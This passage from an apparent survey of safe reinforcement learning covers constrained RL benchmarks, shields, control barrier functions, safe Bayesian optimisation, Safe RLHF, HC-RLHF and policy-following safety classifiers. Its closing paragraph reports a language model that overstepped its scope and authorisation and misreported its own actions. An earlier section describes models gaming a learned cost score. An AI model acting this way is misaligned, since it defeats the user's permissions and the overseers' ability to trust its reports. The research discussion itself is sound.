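| Alternating reward and cost steps (CRPO) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The Lagrangian method exceeded the limit in one of the 24 tasks, but it usually earned less reward than the other methods. P3O earned the most reward among safe policies in eight tasks but exceeded the limit in seven. The fixed penalty exceeded the limit in one environment at the easiest level and in six at the hardest, which suggests that a penalty weight that works for one task may not work for a harder version.

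The comparison did not include CPO. FOCOPS, like CPO, limits how far each update can move the policy, but its results do not show how CPO would have done. The reward rankings also depend on tuning. In one task, changing a general training setting raised the reward of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS.

These figures don't measure the share of episodes in which something went wrong, because a policy that is safe on average can still have some episodes with very high cost. The comparison gave the robots direct measurements of their position and surroundings. When they had to learn from camera images instead, no method learned a useful policy in five of the eight environments, even without a safety limit.

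Mestres and colleagues measured the share of simulated episodes with at least one violation. On a squatting task for a humanoid robot, their method had fewer violations than CPO or the Lagrangian method. Ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as their method and performed about as well, but the right penalty varied a lot between tasks.

### Tests on real robots

Mestres and colleagues then transferred their policies from the simulator to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. This shows that the transfer can work, but not how often it fails.

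A policy can meet its limit in simulation and exceed it on a real robot, because no simulator reproduces friction, delays and mass exactly. A common precaution is to train in many simulators with randomly varied physics. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. The policies met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines. Averaging costs over many simulators can hide high costs in the one that most resembles the real world.

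SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost where the simulators' predictions of what happens next differ. If one simulator predicts that the robot will stay upright on a sharp turn and another predicts that it will fall, the penalty raises the turn's cost and the policy learns to avoid it. With this change, the average cost stayed within the limit on both machines. The four-legged robot completed every trial without falling, while policies from an earlier robust method followed their commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

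The proof that SPiDR is safe on the real machine holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. Nobody can calculate that effect without data from the real machine, so the user has to choose a weight for the penalty. If all the simulators share a mistake, their predictions may agree and the penalty will be too small. The hardware tests used only five trials per policy on the car and ten on the four-legged robot. For a single policy, ten trials without a fall are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

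## Controllers that need the unsafe states or rules described in advance

Methods that limit a summed cost allow some violations, at least while the system is learning. If no violation is acceptable, an engineer can put a check between the learning system and the machine to stop dangerous actions from taking effect. The check has to recognise dangerous actions before anyone has tried them, so the user has to supply the necessary knowledge. Shields need a logical rule and a model of the environment. Control barrier functions need the system's physics and a formula for the safe set, which is the set of states the system is allowed to be in. Safe Bayesian optimisation needs a safe starting point and a bound on how irregular the safety function can be.

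### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build the checking program automatically from two inputs. The first is a safety rule in temporal logic, a notation that uses operators such as "always" and "next" to make statements about sequences of events. The second is an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that covers everything the environment might do.

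One example is a controller that learns to run a hot-water tank cheaply. The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The translation from temporal logic automatically adds the memory needed to enforce the three-second minimum.

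The program then treats safety as a game between the controller and the environment:

1. It combines the rule and the abstraction into one set of game states, 602 in the tank example.
2. It marks every state that breaks the rule as lost. It also marks any state from which the environment could force a loss whatever the controller did, and repeats this until it finds no more.
3. It allows an action only if every possible response from the environment leads to an unmarked state.

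Once the valve opens, up to 6 litres can enter before it may close again. The shield therefore keeps the valve shut when the level is above 93 litres, well before the tank is full. Up to 3 litres can drain after the valve closes, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

A shield can give the learning system a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace unsafe actions after the system chooses them. The second kind also works with a policy that has already been trained, including one from a vendor. A shield of this kind used during training must stay on afterwards, because the policy may have come to depend on its corrections.

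Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks the rule during or after training, as long as the environment stays within the abstraction. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. Neither proof applies if the abstraction is wrong. For example, if a pressure surge raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102 before the valve was allowed to close.

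The method accepts only rules whose violation becomes certain after a finite time, such as "never overflow". It excludes "return to the charger eventually", because the robot could always still return later. It also cannot express "overflow in at most 1% of weeks", because the game does not include probabilities. If the abstraction includes gusts strong enough to crash a drone from any position, the program marks every state as lost and no shield exists, even if such gusts are very rare.

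### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The user also supplies equations for how the state changes under each action u. The controller may take only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the user chooses. Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. A small program usually enforces this by making the least change to the proposed action that satisfies the condition.

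Suppose a car is d metres from a stationary obstacle, travels at v metres per second and can brake at up to a metres per second squared. The distance left over after an emergency stop is

h = d − v²/(2a).

If u is the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s on a dry road with a = 8, a car 30 metres away has h = 5. With α = 1 per second, it must brake at at least 6 m/s², whereas at 45 metres it could coast. When h reaches zero, it must brake as hard as it can.

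| Road | Hardest braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | h at 30 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 | 25 m | 5 |
| Wet | 4 | 50 m | −20 |
| Icy | 1 | 200 m | −170 |

A program set up for a dry road therefore labels the car safe at 30 metres, even though the car can no longer stop in time on a wet road. The program commands braking at 6 m/s², but the tyres deliver only 4 m/s². The calculated h reaches zero only after the car has travelled another 10 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h.

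The user could set a to 4 permanently, but the car would then have to keep twice the distance on dry roads. Allowing for ice would take eight times the distance.

The example also shows that users cannot simply write down the harm they want to avoid, because a usable h must account for the car's physics. Setting h = d identifies a collision, which happens when the distance reaches zero, but not whether the car can still avoid one. A car 1 metre from a wall at 20 m/s has a positive d but cannot stop in time. With h = d, the condition also reduces to v ≤ αd, which the brakes cannot affect at that instant. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) note that barrier methods typically assume explicit knowledge of the dynamics and require someone to construct a valid function by hand, which limits their use in complex systems.

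### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Some systems can be tested even though nobody has equations for them. An engineer might tune a robot's controller by trying different settings, or a doctor might adjust a brain stimulator while asking the patient how it feels. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is designed to find the best setting without ever testing one whose score falls below a safety threshold.

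Suppose the patient's comfort score must never fall below 4. The doctor supplies one or more settings known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the score can change per step of the dial. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

1. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This statistical model gives each setting a predicted score and a standard deviation, which is larger where there are few results nearby.
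2. It calculates a lower bound for each setting, equal to the predicted score minus β standard deviations.
3. It adds a new setting to the safe set if the lower bound at some safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least 4.
4. It tests the most uncertain setting in the safe set among those that might be the best or might help to enlarge the set.

If the lower bound at step 5 of the dial is 10 and L is 2, every setting within three steps is safe. But if comfort can really change by 6 points per step, only the settings one step away are certain to be safe.

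The multiplier β must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds hold simultaneously at every setting and in every round. β is the norm of the unknown score function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) plus a term for measurement noise. The norm measures how large and irregular the function is, and the user must supply an upper bound on it.

### Why the regularity bound is hard to know

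A speed limit or a braking distance has a physical meaning that an engineer can check, but the RKHS norm depends on the kernel, a formula for how similar the scores at two settings should be, and on the kernel's length scale, the distance over which that similarity fades. With the common squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 1, a score that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 needs a norm of at least 1.26. If the same rise happens over a distance of 0.1, the norm must be at least 10. Keeping the distance at 1 but changing the length scale to 10 also raises the minimum to 10, so the same comfort scores can need very different bounds depending on a modelling choice.

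Data alone cannot answer the question, because any finite set of tests could miss a narrow dip between two tested settings. The doctor could look for such dips by testing more settings, but would first need to know that those settings were safe.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that programmers had mostly avoided the problem by setting β to a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4. Such shortcuts remove the guarantee, and to the researchers' knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used one.

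They tested the shortcut, β = 2, on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. The formula gives a β above 10 for these functions, so the shortcut uses less than a fifth of the value the proof requires. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy points and checked whether the function stayed inside the predicted band. On average, it left the band in 2,727 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the shortcut worked far better for some functions than for others.

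Leaving the band does not always lead to an unsafe test, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function. It tested at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs, or 29%. They had given it a valid Lipschitz constant, 10% above the function's steepest slope, which a real user would not have known. One artificial function cannot show how often real applications fail, and they acknowledge that others have reported success with fixed values of β. But an engineer who must not damage the robot even once cannot find a good β by trial and error.

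### Replacing the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues offer two main alternatives. One is Real-β-SafeOpt, which calculates β from a newer formula that a computer can evaluate and that often gives values not much larger than the shortcuts do. This restores the guarantee but still requires a bound on the norm. A follow-up paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure these algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a bound.

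The other alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the norm from the safety check. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose which settings are worth testing, but determines which are safe using only the Lipschitz constant L and a limit on measurement noise. If the patient reports a score of 10, the noise is at most 1 and L is 2, then the true score is at least 9 and every setting within 2.5 steps is safe. Fiedler and colleagues report that LoSBO stayed safe in their experiments and outperformed existing methods on several classes of function. They also developed a version for problems with more dials, because SafeOpt searches a grid, which would have a trillion points for six dials with 100 positions each.

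A Lipschitz constant at least has units, such as comfort points per step, so a doctor may be able to judge whether a value is plausible. However, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that users do not know the noise limit or the Lipschitz constant either, and that estimating the constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. A sudden failure also breaks the assumption that the score changes at a limited rate. If a robot walks well at one setting and falls over at the next, its score may drop faster than any constant the engineer would have chosen allows.

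Other researchers still use the norm but estimate it from data. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) calculate a bound on the norm and apply it locally, so that one irregular region need not make the algorithm cautious everywhere. They tested the method in simulation and on hardware. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* proves a safety guarantee for the whole algorithm, whereas earlier work had guaranteed only the estimate. Data cannot rule out a narrow dip in the function, so any such guarantee must replace the norm bound with some other assumption about it.

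### Learning the dynamics instead of supplying them

Two recent methods apply similar statistics to moving systems whose equations the user does not know. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) learns the dynamics while the system operates. The user defines the safe set with limits on each variable, flat-sided regions, and obstacles to avoid, and can combine these into irregular shapes. The user must also provide a simple backup controller and a region that the system never leaves under that controller.

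Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the learned policy took that action and the backup controller then took over. The prediction is a series of ellipsoids that should contain the true state with high probability. If they all lie in the safe set and the last lies in the backup controller's region, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts. Goodall calculates the ellipsoids directly because checking by repeated simulation would be too slow. For a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, he says this would take about 46,000 simulations per action, although the formula he cites gives about 460,000.

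In ten simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and steering around obstacles, the method had no violations at the end of training in any of five runs. Its theoretical guarantee was weaker, with a 90% to 99% probability of safety per episode, depending on the task. CPO, which limits a summed cost, had safety probabilities between 90% and 100%, but it did not have the backup controller.

The method committed safety violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data. The proof does not cover this period, which may be the most dangerous one for a physical robot, because it assumes the model's uncertainty estimates are already accurate.

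In the hardest task, a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The perfect safety record was therefore due to the backup controller, and the robot gained nothing from learning. Goodall attributes this to the small region in which the backup controller could be verified.

The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) accepts any safe region that the user can describe with a function of the state. It starts with at least one plan of action known to be safe and one known to return the system to a place where it can restart, then tries new plans whose estimated safety is high enough. The method requires smooth dynamics and bounds on RKHS norms. Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider this a reasonable minimum and suggest that users who don't know the bounds choose a large value,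 which is safe but slows exploration.

Their definition of safety requires the system to be in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment, not throughout a run, so a system can meet it even if every run is unsafe at some point. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a run has ten equal periods. If every run leaves the safe region during exactly one period, chosen at random, the system is safe with probability 0.9 at any given moment, which meets the requirement.

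The researchers tested the method on one simulated vehicle moving in a square with a turbulent patch. A thousand rounds of exploration took less than 32 minutes. With ε = 0.1, the method explored too few plans to predict accurately how safe the others were. Its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.70, which is very large for a probability, compared with 0.002 without a safety limit. The researchers also treated the multipliers that play the role of β as settings to tune, so the experiment does not show that a user could derive them from a known norm.

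### Certifying a controller in a simulator

Curcio and colleagues require a simulator instead of equations describing the dynamics. For each constraint, the user supplies a function that scores every step, and a policy is safe in a scenario only if no step has a positive score. A constraint can be any limit the simulator can calculate, such as a maximum speed or a ban on falling. Their algorithm trains a policy, tests it on random scenarios, adds any failures to the training set and repeats.

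The final policy comes with a certificate that resembles a Seldonian guarantee. With at least 99% confidence, the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios. By the exact binomial bound, a single test needs 459 scenarios without a failure to support this. Curcio and colleagues used well over 1,000. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 scenarios, so repeating the test after each failure weakens the guarantee only slightly.

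In the first comparison, only 6 of 25 published policies for simulated walking and hopping robots passed the same safety test, while the paper's own algorithm produced certified policies for all four robots. It also produced certified policies for six tasks with a speed limit that conflicted with the reward, and for versions of these tasks with noisy sensors and motors.

The certificate allows the humanoid robot to fail in up to 1% of scenarios, although Curcio and colleagues write that the robot never falls, whatever its starting position. The certificate also applies only to the simulator. The humanoid took 16.6 hours of computing on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one, while standard methods took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card.

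### Camera images and open-ended tasks

All these checks need measurements of the quantities in the rule. A water gauge gives the level directly, but a camera gives millions of pixel values, and nobody can write down the set of images in which a car is too close to a pedestrian. Another model must estimate the distance from the image. If it estimates 30 metres when the true distance is 24, the dry-road formula gives h = 5 instead of −1. If it fails to detect the pedestrian, there is no distance to put in the formula. The proof for the barrier function remains valid, but applying it depends on an image model that the proof does not cover.

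Some shields handle camera input by learning a compact model of the world from images. Goodall, who has worked on such systems, says they often lack strict guarantees. A user could test the image model on held-out pictures, but would again have to accept a failure probability, collect data and assume that future scenes resemble past ones.

Open-ended tasks are hard to cover with rules written in advance, even for a robot with perfect sensors. A user who tells a household robot to tidy a kitchen without ruining anything can forbid certain things beforehand, such as gripping too hard or touching the stove, but the list will be incomplete. For example, throwing away a scrap of paper is harmless unless it has a phone number on it.

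### The case for fixed rules

When sensors measure the relevant states and engineers understand the physics, a rule written in advance has advantages over statistical methods. An inspector can confirm the tank's 93-litre limit with a line of arithmetic, which is much easier than checking a neural network that has learned when to close the valve. The shield also works with any learning algorithm, so the owner can retrain the policy without repeating the safety proof.

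Fixed rules also handle rare disasters better than data alone. Even with the exact binomial bound, a user would need about 3 million cases without a failure to certify from data that a failure happens at most once in a million cases. A shield that keeps a tank from overflowing needs no examples of overflows, because the limits on inflow and outflow already determine which actions could cause one.

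The assumptions are also explicit enough to monitor. A technician can measure how hard a car brakes on a wet road, and a program can raise an alarm if the tank gains 3 litres in a second when the model allows at most 2. After an accident, investigators can find out whether the rule, the measurement or the physical model was wrong. They may also find that nobody wrote a rule for the harm that occurred. For example, the tank's shield controls the water level but would not stop the heater from making the water scalding hot.

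## Definitions of harm fixed during language model training

Nobody has a formula that recognises a harmful chatbot reply, so developers of language models often learn the definition from people. This differs from counting a bank's refusals or measuring the water in a tank, which a program can do directly. Developers pay annotators to compare replies, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its score as the measure of harm. The definition therefore depends on the annotators, their instructions and the threshold on the score, all of which the developer settles before users see the model.

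### Safe RLHF

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A single choice has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which conflict when someone asks how to become a serial killer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements:

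1. Annotators check each reply against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. They rank replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The researchers train a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
4. They train the language model to maximise average reward while limiting average cost, using the Lagrangian method described earlier.

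The researchers wanted C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and reply y. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and replaced it with

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d demands a lower average cost. In the terms used here, the tolerance τ is −d. Each cost describes one complete reply, so nothing adds up over a conversation, and the method covers only single exchanges.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful replies and added them to the training set. On their evaluation prompts, the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, while ratings of helpfulness rose. They also tried subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, but none of the seven multiples they tested, from 0.01 to 100,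 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

The evaluation used many prompts built around the same 14 categories, and the crowdworkers again supplied the labels. The drop to 2.45% therefore shows that the model learned this definition of harm well, but it is weaker evidence about harms the categories leave out.

### HC-RLHF

Safe RLHF has no failure probability δ. *HC-RLHF*, the method that Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adds one by running a Seldonian safety test on held-out prompts after training. To make candidates more likely to pass, training enforces a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

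average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

K allows for sampling error in the training batches and in the later safety test. The researchers multiply the first allowance by 4 and the second by 2, values they chose by experiment. With 128 replies per batch, 4,000 replies in the safety test and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.5, so if costs have a standard deviation of 6, training must push the average about 3 points below τ. The safety test, which uses Student's t-test, requires an average only about 0.12 points below τ.

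The experiments covered Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, which have roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The cost model rated 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's replies as safe on each of them. When HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both gave safe replies, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher 70% of the time with Llama and 92% with Qwen2.5-3B.

The researchers also had an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, compare replies from the two Llama versions.

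| Comparison | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Overall quality, safety-related prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |

These gains must come from the pessimistic constraint, because a safety test can reject a model but cannot improve it. The comparison does not show how Safe RLHF would have done with an equally strict target.

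To check the guarantee, the researchers trained the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 data points, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent and the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes would be only 4%. But none of the candidates were unsafe, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the test would catch one that was.

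Another experiment trained Llama once at each of five limits on average cost. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. The published algorithm's safety test mistakenly compares the bound on average cost with zero instead of the limit, τ, so a model with an average cost of −1 could pass when τ = −12. The proof has the same error, and subtracting τ from each cost would correct both.

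### What a cost of zero means

A limit of zero is only useful if zero separates harmless replies from harmful ones. Rankings alone cannot establish this. Both papers use the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts how likely an annotator is to call reply A more harmful than reply B:

Pr(A is more harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C(A) − C(B)))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the costs. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the probability is 88%. Subtracting 5 from both gives −2 and −4, which leaves the probability unchanged but lowers the average from 2 to −3. A model that alternated between these replies would therefore break a limit of zero on the first scale and meet it on the second.

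Annotators only compare replies that answer the same prompt, so the offset could even differ between prompts. Collecting more rankings would not determine the offset, because every offset predicts them equally well.

Dai and colleagues solve this by using the safety labels to add a training penalty when a reply labelled harmful scores below zero or one labelled safe scores above it. This is equivalent to comparing every reply with an imaginary one that scores exactly zero. In tests, the sign of the score matched the annotators' label for about 86% of replies when the researchers combined data from all three rounds.

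HC-RLHF omits this penalty and trains its cost model on rankings alone. Chittepu and colleagues still treat a cost above zero as harmful, but they give no procedure for setting the border between safe and harmful replies at zero. Training on ranked pairs cannot correct an offset in the model's final layer, because the offset cancels when one reply's cost is subtracted from another's. The figure of 97% to 99% safe replies therefore depends on a threshold they do not explain, although the comparisons by GPT-4o mini do not depend on it.

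A user could fix this by labelling a sample of replies and setting τ based on the costs of those labelled safe. The user could also compare the new model's average cost with the current model's on the same prompts, which cancels any offset, even one that varies between prompts. As in the insulin experiment, this comparison only rules out an increase in harm.

### What the guarantee covers

Even with a meaningful zero, HC-RLHF certifies only that the average score from one learned cost model is within the limit, for prompts like those in the safety test. The cost model can be wrong, and a language model trained to lower its score may learn to write harmful replies that get a low score. Chittepu and colleagues describe a similar problem with learned rewards, where the score keeps rising while the replies get worse. Their safety test would not detect it if replies became more harmful in this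 way, because the test uses the same cost model as the training.

An average can also hide rare, severe harm, as with the robots' collisions. Suppose one reply in 1,000 gives working instructions for a poison and has a cost of 20. These replies add only 0.02 to the average cost, so slightly lower costs on other replies could offset them. A safety test on 4,000 prompts would produce about four such replies, and the model could still pass comfortably.

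Common harms can disappear into the average in the same way. If harmful replies have a cost of 10 and harmless ones a cost of −2, the average stays at or below zero as long as at most one reply in six (17%) is harmful. If training lowers the cost of harmless replies to −4, for example by making recipe advice more cautious, the permitted share rises to 29%, even though the extra caution does nothing for the people who receive harmful replies.

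The scores do not measure severity on a common scale. Annotators never compare an insult in reply to one prompt with poison instructions in reply to another. The safety labels indicate that both should score above zero, but not how much worse the instructions are.

One approach is to judge each reply separately, similar to a per-step limit for a robot. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls a reply safe only if its own cost is at most zero.

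*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), from the University of Massachusetts laboratory that developed HC-RLHF, compares the whole distribution of a model's harm scores (costs) with that of a reference model. It uses a condition called first-order stochastic dominance, under which the new model may exceed any given score no more often than the reference model does. If 2% of the reference model's replies score above 10, at most 2% of the new model's may. The paper reports less harmful replies than methods that limit the average score, with competitive helpfulness. Training only approximates the condition, however, and if the reference model had rare severe failures, the condition would still permit them in the new model.

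Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and apply the cost model while the language model writes a reply, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). This makes the balance between helpfulness and harm easier to adjust, but the cost model still uses the annotators' definition of harm.

### Whose judgement the cost model learns

Annotators often disagree about which of two replies is more harmful, even when they have the same instructions. In Dai and colleagues' project, their agreement rate was 66.53% for safety and 69.00% for helpfulness. It was only 61.65% when they had to give one combined judgement, so separating the questions increased agreement.

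When the researchers checked the separate judgements, they approved at least 90%. This shows that the crowdworkers usually applied the guidelines as intended, but it doesn't show whether other people would accept them. The crowdworkers came through one data partner and met regularly in person, so they probably lived in the same area.

A cost model can make disagreement between annotators look like a small difference in harm. If 95 out of 100 annotators consider reply A slightly worse than reply B, the Bradley–Terry model puts the replies' scores 2.9 points apart. If 60 consider A far worse and 40 consider B worse, the difference is only 0.4. The scores depend on how many annotators rank A as worse, not on how much worse they consider it, and they don't show who disagreed.

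The list of categories also affects agreement. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to sort prompts by type of risk and compared its answers with human judgements. GPT-4 and the human judgements agreed on 83% of prompts with the researchers' own eight categories, but on only 65% with those of BeaverTails, the data set whose annotation method Safe RLHF follows. The researchers attribute the difference to their own categories' shorter, less overlapping definitions.

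Some disagreements come from different needs or norms, and clearer definitions would not remove them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that does not want stories about alcohol, which many other publishers would accept. A video game studio may want bloody battle scenes that a school would reject. One cost model with one threshold cannot suit all of them.

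### Changing the definition without retraining

Zhang and colleagues train a language model to follow a written description of acceptable content, called a safety config. Their example for a game studio permits blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. The model's provider reviews the config and adds it to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's message. Ordinary users cannot change the config.

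To teach the model to follow such descriptions, the researchers combined eight risk categories in all 256 possible ways and wrote each combination in ten styles. They produced 122,000 pairs of better and worse replies. In scoring the replies, they penalised a forbidden risk most heavily, then failure to answer, and an allowed risk least. Which of two replies counts as better can therefore depend on the description.

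The researchers tested the method, CoSAlign, on 3,200 prompts under eight configs. Three of the configs involved weapons, drugs or sexual content, which they had left out of the training configs. The table shows the share of replies that were helpful and safe, and the share that were helpful but broke the config.

| Model | Familiar configs: safe | Familiar configs: unsafe | Unfamiliar configs: safe | Unfamiliar configs: unsafe |
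|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with config and five examples | 28.6% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o with config | 32.8% | 0.8% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with CoSAlign | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| The same, checking its own replies | 45.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% |

CoSAlign roughly doubled the share of helpful, safe replies under unfamiliar configs, but raised the share of unsafe ones from 3% to 8%. Zhang and colleagues rank the methods with a score that adds the helpfulness of safe replies and subtracts that of unsafe ones. The score works like a soft constraint whose weight the researchers chose. CoSAlign ranks first by a wide margin on this score, but a user who tolerates at most 5% unsafe replies could accept only the other three methods.

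People also judged replies to 200 prompts written for five realistic uses, including the game studio and the publisher. They rated 77% of CoSAlign's replies helpful and safe, and 8% helpful but unsafe. The model had particular trouble with requests that the config only partly allowed.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

A developer can add a classifier that checks a language model's messages instead of changing the model itself. Most of these classifiers have a fixed list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard began with six categories and later used 13, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls classifiers with fixed lists "prebaked".

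OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It takes the developer's policy and the content as input and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. The developer can change the definition of harm by editing the policy.

In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the 120b model scored 46.3% and the 20b model 43.6% on a test with several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking. An answer counted as correct only if the labels for every policy were right, so the scores are lower than accuracy on a single policy would be. For example, a classifier that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

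*BELLS-O* (2026), an outside test, found that the smaller version detected between 71% and 99% of harmful exchanges, depending on the category of harm. Qwen3Guard 8B, an even smaller classifier, detected a larger share in 10 of the 11 categories when run in its strict setting. Detection rates do not show how many harmless messages each classifier would have blocked.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform one that reasons from a policy. It also warns that the reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computing power, and that the written explanation may include rules that are not in the policy. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content needs the full check. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of the company's total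 computing power in some recent launches.

The quality of the written policy can matter as much as the choice of classifier. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops people from sending confidential material to coding assistants. Its developers gave one model different versions of the policy and tested each on the same 927 prompts.

| Policy text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full policy in ordinary language | 96.8% |
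| The same policy as structured data | 90.7% |
| One line | 64.6% |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 61.4% |

The one-line policy was barely better than irrelevant text. The full version took a median of 0.67 seconds per prompt, and one prompt in twenty took more than about 2.4 seconds.

Newer classifiers are more accurate on some policies, but no single one is best everywhere. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that its model was 89.5% accurate on one benchmark of user-defined policies, compared with 76.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But AdaGuard missed 18% of the unsafe cases, while GPT-5.2 missed only 6%. GPT-5.2 was less accurate because it wrongly flagged about 42% of the safe cases. On a second benchmark, GPT-5.2 was better overall. Given these figures, a hospital and a discussion forum could reasonably choose different classifiers.

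Training on more policies does not solve the problem of unfamiliar ones. *UniGuard* (2026) raised its score on one policy benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26 by training on rules from the same domain, but its scores on two other benchmarks hardly changed.

A classifier can also give the right answer without following the policy. *LPG* (2026) took cases that broke a policy and deleted only the rules they broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to follow users' policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. A classifier could therefore keep enforcing a rule after a platform removes it.

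Safety training can interfere with classification too. In *GMP* (2026), a test of moderation under changing rules, the original gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on more than 90% of items, often returning an empty answer. OpenAI trained the safeguard version to classify such content, so this result may not apply to it.

Controllable Safety Alignment and these classifiers let users change the definition of harm quickly, but none of the results above provides a failure probability δ for a new policy. Users could add a Seldonian safety test by labelling fresh examples. PolicyGuard missed 13 of the roughly 370 prompts it should have blocked, so by the exact binomial bound its true miss rate on similar prompts is at most about 5.5%, with 95% confidence. A different policy would need its own labelled examples, so testing it may take weeks even if a platform can write the new rules in an afternoon.

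### When harm depends on permission

Language models increasingly act as agents that can run programs, change files and send messages. The same action can be helpful or harmful depending on whether the user allowed it. For example, deleting old records is useful if the user asked for it, but destructive if they asked only for a summary.

In September 2026, partly for this reason, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done.

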